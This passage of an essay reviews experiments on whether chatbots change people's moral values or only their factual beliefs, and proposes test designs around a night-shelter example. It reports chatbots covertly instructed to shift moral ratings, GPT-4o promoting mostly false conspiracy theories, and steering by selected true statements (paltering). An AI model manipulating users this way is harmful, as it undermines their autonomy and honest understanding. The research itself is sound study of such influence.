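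Users may not want a chatbot to leave moral judgments to them, either. Anthropic reports that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Most users in such conversations about values had asked for moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?" Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training so that a chatbot learns to give the ones people prefer. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, the share of disempowering answers changed little. Training of this kind would therefore do little to make a chatbot leave moral judgments to its users.

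### The misinformed smoker

An AI acting on someone's behalf may also have to choose between what the person wants now and what they would want if they knew more. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) considers a person who values smoking because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health, and who would not smoke otherwise. Should an AI help this person smoke?

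The question comes at the end of a paper on how an AI could work out what people value. Behaviour alone is a poor guide, because a man who picks up a can of anchovies may want tuna and have misread the label. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI should also consider how a person's values depend on one another. For example, a woman who gets a flu vaccination probably values it only because she values avoiding flu and believes that the vaccine helps.

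He proposes that the value of an outcome to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose the smoker gives the pleasure of smoking a value of 10 and serious illness a value of −100. If he thinks smoking raises his chance of illness by 1 percentage point, the expected loss is 1, so smoking is worth 9 to him. If it really raises the chance by 30 points, the expected loss is 30 and smoking is worth −20. The values he gives to pleasure and illness are the same in both calculations. His judgment in favour of smoking is non-basic, and an AI that recorded only that he values cigarettes would miss this.

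De Font-Reaulx leaves the question open. A chatbot can usually tell the smoker about the risk, an option the question omits. If he believes it and quits, what he wants matches what he would want if informed. Mowshowitz likewise reads the rule in the Model Spec as requiring the AI to warn people about a foolish choice but then let them make it.

The AI still faces the choice when the smoker ignores the warning or doesn't believe it. Serving what he would want if informed then means overriding what he says, based on a prediction about him. De Font-Reaulx can stipulate that this person would not smoke if he knew the risk, but a real AI would have to infer it. People are often wrong about their own conditional judgments, and an AI that learns from what they say and do may repeat their mistakes. The smoker may also have other reasons, such as the friends he meets outside the office, that would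 be enough to keep him smoking. If he hears the warning and carries on, he may disbelieve it, think the pleasure is worth the risk, or want to stop and be unable to. In the last case, he might want the AI to refuse to order his cigarettes.

"What he would want if informed" is also ambiguous. It could mean the calculated verdict of −20 that his present values give once he knows the true risk. Or it could mean what he would want after learning the risk through experience, perhaps by spending a month on a cancer ward. That month might teach him the risk, but it might also make him dread illness far more than he does now. An AI that refused him cigarettes on those grounds would be serving values he doesn't yet have.

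## Testing whether a chatbot changed only a person's factual beliefs

A transcript seldom shows whether a chatbot corrected someone's beliefs or changed their values, but researchers can question people before and after the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their rating. It urged leniency if the rating was above 5, strictness if it was below 5, and one or the other at random if it was exactly 5. After rating the other four, they chatted with a control chatbot about neutral topics such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each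 act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot urged strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot urged leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that brief conversations can change people's core moral values. The sample is small, so the size of these changes is uncertain. The chatbot also pushed every rating that didn't begin at exactly 5 towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway because of regression to the mean. Someone who rates an act 8 may be in an unusually stern mood, and will probably give a lower rating another day. The average control rating can't reveal this drift, because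 high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel each other out.

To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues separated the control ratings that began above 5 from those that began below. Neither set changed significantly right after the neutral chat, so regression does not explain the immediate effect of the persuasive chat. The two-week results are less certain because the control ratings that began above 5 had also fallen by then. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the fall in the control ratings suggests that some of the change would have happened without the persuasive chat. For ratings that began below 5, the two-week comparison was inconclusive.

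Thinking about an act for five minutes might also make a person's rating of it less extreme, whichever way the chatbot pushes. The control conversations can't rule this out, because they were about cats and dogs. A better control chatbot would discuss the manager without taking a side.

The scenarios were one-sentence inventions, so the chatbot had no factual error to correct, but it may have changed what people assumed about them. It was instructed to raise motives, pressures and the chance of undoing the harm when urging leniency, and foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives when urging strictness. Suppose a student first pictures a better-qualified colleague losing the promotion, and rates the manager at 8. When the chatbot asks whether the promotion could be reversed, she pictures a three-month trial instead and changes her rating to 6. If she would have given a three-month trial a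 6 from the start, her conditional judgments have not changed.

Teng and colleagues did not record what people assumed, so we can't tell from their results whether the conversation changed people's assumptions or their values. Before and after the conversation, they could have asked people to rate a fuller scenario in which the promotion is permanent and a better candidate is passed over. A shift in that rating would be stronger evidence that values had changed.

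### When an AI corrects a belief

Experiments in which an AI corrects real mistakes grew out of research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. *Just the Facts* (2026) raises the possibility that part of this fall came from the timing of the first rating, which people gave just after setting out their evidence for the theory. One follow-up experiment therefore asked for the rating before the evidence.

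Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, measured both people's belief in a conspiracy theory and their opinion of Jews, which might depend on that belief. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Claude argued against the theory with some of them and discussed working from home with others. Belief fell by 13.1 points more in the first group, on a scale from 0 to 100, but the two groups ended up with almost the same opinion of Jews. The debunking clearly improved opinions only among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable one, raising their ratings by 7.33 points.

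One explanation is that some of these 266 people disliked Jews partly because they believed the theory, while most of the others had never let it affect their opinion. But the conversation may also have made people more sympathetic in some other way.

How much an opinion changes seems to depend a good deal on which belief the AI corrects. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) reports two experiments in which people described a strong opinion and the factual belief central to it. An AI then argued against either that belief or another relevant one they had not mentioned. Both kinds of argument weakened the targeted belief, but opinions changed more, and for longer, when the AI challenged the central one. We would expect this from Sen's account of non-basic judgments.

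A conversation that corrects people's factual beliefs can also change their intentions in some other way. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) studied 1,201 Americans worried about climate change. Some talked to a chatbot that had climate data and instructions to personalise its advice, while others searched the web or did neither. The chatbot's users ranked 14 actions by their effect on emissions more accurately than people who got no information, but not clearly more accurately than the web searchers. Yet they expressed stronger intentions to take the most effective actions than the web searchers did, and their better rankings did not explain this. Perhaps the chatbot encouraged them or gave them practical advice. They did not support climate policies more than the other groups did.

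An AI can also change an attitude without correcting anything. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues found that prejudice fell slightly after an AI encouraged people to take the immigrants' perspective. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a deontological chatbot, which judges acts more by moral rules than by their results. People who talked to it became more deontological. This shift made them less willing to vote for the death penalty, although their stated agreement with the policy did not change in the same way.

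People may even change their values to keep their verdict. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* (Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave, 2024) reports an experiment without AI in which some of the 962 American participants were told that about 15% of Mexican immigrants received food stamps. People who had guessed too high accepted the figure but were no more likely to want more immigration. Those who had overestimated most also lowered the share of immigrants they thought should be allowed food stamps, by 9.8 points compared with similar people who had not seen the figure. Rovelo and colleagues call this moving the goalposts.

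If they are right, these people resemble the woman in the first section who learned that the poor had lost and, in the same conversation, stopped caring about it. But the researchers had not planned the analysis that produced this result, and there is a more innocent explanation. People who learn that fewer immigrants receive food stamps than they thought may conclude that fewer need them, and therefore that fewer should get them. Either way, the researchers could detect the change only because they asked about the acceptable share again after the correction.

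In most of these experiments, people's beliefs moved towards the evidence, but their judgments changed with them only for some people and some beliefs. The averages don't show how many people reached the judgment their own values implied.

### A before-and-after test

Suppose 100 residents of a town think the council ought to close a night shelter for homeless people. They all believe that burglaries rose after it opened, but police records show that they did not. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot can correct this belief without changing anyone's values could take five steps:

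1. Ask each resident whether they would still want to close the shelter if burglaries had not risen, and ask similar questions about other facts, such as its cost.
2. Have the chatbot correct the belief about burglaries.
3. Ask whether the residents now believe that burglaries did not rise, and set aside those who don't.
4. Ask for their verdict on the shelter and compare it with their forecast.
5. Repeat the other conditional questions.

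The third step is necessary because a man who thinks the police invented the figures has not tested his forecast. For simplicity, suppose all 100 residents accept the records.

| Forecast before the correction | Now want to keep the shelter | Still want to close it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would change my mind" | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| "I would not change my mind" | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The verdicts alone show that 55 people changed their minds. The forecasts show that 45 of them reached the verdict they had predicted, so those 45 changes can be explained without assuming that the chatbot changed anyone's values.

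The 30 people who expected to keep their view, and did, had said that burglaries were irrelevant to it. They may object to the cost of the shelter, in which case a different fact could still change their minds.

Fifteen people said they would change their minds and then did not. Some may have remembered a reason they had left out, like the retired shopkeeper who had unstated reasons for the rule about the money supply. Others may have changed what it would take to persuade them. Repeating the other questions could help distinguish the two groups. Suppose a man said beforehand that he could put up with a noisy shelter as long as it caused no burglaries. If he now says that the noise alone is reason enough to close it, his conditional judgment has changed.

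The chatbot's developer should worry most about the 10 people who said the fact would make no difference and then changed their minds. The chatbot may have changed their values, perhaps by describing a winter night on the street, or it may have mentioned some other fact that mattered to them. They may also have misjudged their own views, as many people seem to do when they say that no benefit could justify genetically modified food.

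Asking for a forecast could affect the result, because people who have just predicted that they will change their minds may do so to look consistent. Researchers can check this by asking only half of the residents for forecasts. If both halves end up with about the same verdicts, asking probably had little effect.

### Adding a group that gets only the fact

To find out whether the chatbot caused the 10 unexpected changes, researchers could choose another 100 residents at random and show them one sentence with the police figures. Suppose 40 of this group also say beforehand that the fact would not change their minds.

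If 9 of those 40 change their minds anyway, most of the unexpected changes in the chatbot group probably come from poor forecasts, since one sentence of figures is unlikely to change anyone's values. If only 1 does, the conversation probably had some effect beyond conveying the fact. If 5 do, the difference between 5 and 10 could easily be due to chance, so the researchers would need larger groups.

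The same comparison helps explain why 15 people unexpectedly kept their view. If about 15 people in the other group also fail to change as they predicted, the chatbot did not cause the resistance. If only 3 do, the chatbot may have annoyed people into defending their position. A third group that gets no information would show how many people change their answer for no particular reason. Teng and colleagues' control ratings changed in this way over two weeks.

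The comparison is harder if the chatbot is more convincing than the sentence. Suppose everyone believes the chatbot but only half of the other group believes the sentence. That half may be more trusting than average, or less attached to closing the shelter, so comparing them with everyone in the chatbot group would be misleading. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a fact that almost everyone will accept from either source.

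The two groups also have to receive the same facts. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, some people discussed their main doubt about climate change or climate policy with an AI, while others read a short statement of the scientific consensus. Only the conversation significantly weakened that doubt, and it did more to increase people's willingness to make sacrifices. But an AI that answers a person's own doubt supplies facts that a general statement leaves out, so the difference may come from the extra facts, the conversation or both. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the same uncertainty. It found that conversations with an AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by an AI. To separate the two effects, researchers could list every fact that the chatbot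 gave each person and show the same list to someone else.

Rabb and colleagues included the opposite comparison, telling one group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory but giving no evidence against it. The conversation with Claude reduced belief by 9.26 points more than this warning did, so people were not merely responding to disapproval. A similar group in the town would hear that closing the shelter was heartless but learn nothing about burglaries. If many of them changed their minds, that would show that moral pressure alone could change people's views on this question.

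### Why "only facts" cannot be proved

In the best possible outcome of the test, every forecast comes true, the group that got only the fact reaches the same verdicts, and everyone answers the other conditional questions as they did before. The developer would then want to claim that the chatbot changed only factual beliefs.

A person's values are unchanged only if, for every conceivable set of factual beliefs, they would reach the same verdict before and after talking to the chatbot. The researchers asked only about burglaries, noise and cost, so a woman whose answers all stayed the same may still have become less willing to close the shelter to make room for a school. As with the claim that a judgment is basic, one changed answer can count against the claim that values are unchanged, but no number of matching answers can prove it.

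The claim that a chatbot changed only a person's factual beliefs is in one respect harder to test than Sen's. An interviewer testing whether a priest's judgment about charging interest is basic can ask a better question next week. But researchers who think of a better question after the chatbot conversation have no earlier answer to compare with the new one. They can ask randomly chosen people who have not yet talked to the chatbot, and use those answers to estimate what the others would have said before their conversations. This estimates only averages, so it can't show whether the conversation changed a particular person's values.

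A changed answer is not conclusive either. People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, and someone who had never thought about closing the shelter for a school may be making up a view each time.

Researchers can still look where a change is most likely. If the chatbot described a homeless man's winter, they could ask about other policies for homeless people that have nothing to do with burglary. They could also test many judgments by dividing the questions among participants. If 1,000 participants each answered 10 of 100 conditional questions, chosen at random, about 100 people would answer each question. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of the questions would seem to show a shift by chance, so the researchers would have to repeat those with new participants. If none of the shifts appeared again, the developer could reasonably say that the chatbot had no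 detectable effect on those 100 judgments, which is useful to know but is a weaker claim than that it changed only factual beliefs.

### Steering people with true statements

A chatbot can influence people's verdicts without changing their values. Suppose four things are true of the shelter: burglaries did not rise, 30 people sleep indoors there each night, ambulance calls to the street have doubled, and the council could house the same people in flats for less money. A woman who knows none of this asks a chatbot whether the council ought to close the shelter.

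| What the chatbot tells her | Her verdict |
|---|---|
| Burglaries did not rise, and 30 people sleep indoors | Keep it |
| Ambulance calls have doubled, and flats would cost less | Close it |
| All four facts | Keep it until the flats are ready, then close it |

Her conditional judgments are the same in every row, but she can apply them only to the facts she has heard. A chatbot could therefore steer her toward keeping the shelter open by telling her only the first two facts. The before-and-after test would not detect this. If researchers had asked her beforehand what she would think if burglaries had not risen and 30 people slept there, she would have said "keep it", and her forecast would have been correct.

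In that example she believes nothing false, but she is missing something important. Selected truths can also create false beliefs. A chatbot might say that burglaries fell by 10% in the year the shelter opened, but leave out that they fell by 10% everywhere else. She may conclude that the shelter reduced crime. Researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression.

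In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. About nine in ten of these theories were false. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points.

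Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In many of these, it argued against the theory. In the rest, the effect was 64% as large as it had been without the rule. With the rule, 5.9% of the checkable claims were still false, compared with 22.8% without it. But belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, which suggests that false claims did not cause the whole effect. The experiment measured factual beliefs, but a value judgment that depends on such a belief could change with it.

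Persuaders who are free to lie seldom mislead with true statements alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined 3,563 conversations and found only 51 in which the persuader made misleading statements without also making false ones. The judges who labelled the conversations agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they labelled. A rule against lying may therefore encourage a kind of persuasion that is harder to detect.

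A persuader can also combine selected facts with an appeal to values. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers first surveyed what people cared about in AI policy, such as safety or the speed of development. Human persuaders and o3, an OpenAI model, then tried to persuade people to support a given proposal. They could choose which information to disclose, or convince someone to care more about whatever the proposal did best. o3 was more successful than the humans. Repeating the survey afterwards would help show how much of its success came from changing what people valued.

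Researchers could detect some steering by telling the residents, after the conversation, the relevant facts that the chatbot left out, and then asking for their verdict again. If the woman who wanted to keep the shelter changes her mind when she hears about the flats, her earlier verdict depended on the omission. But someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and the shelter's critics and supporters would probably choose different ones.

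A chatbot would be less likely to steer a person toward a particular moral judgment if it first asked what matters to her, then gave the facts most likely to matter to her on each side. To do this well, it would have to predict which facts would change her judgment, and it would need the same prediction to steer her.
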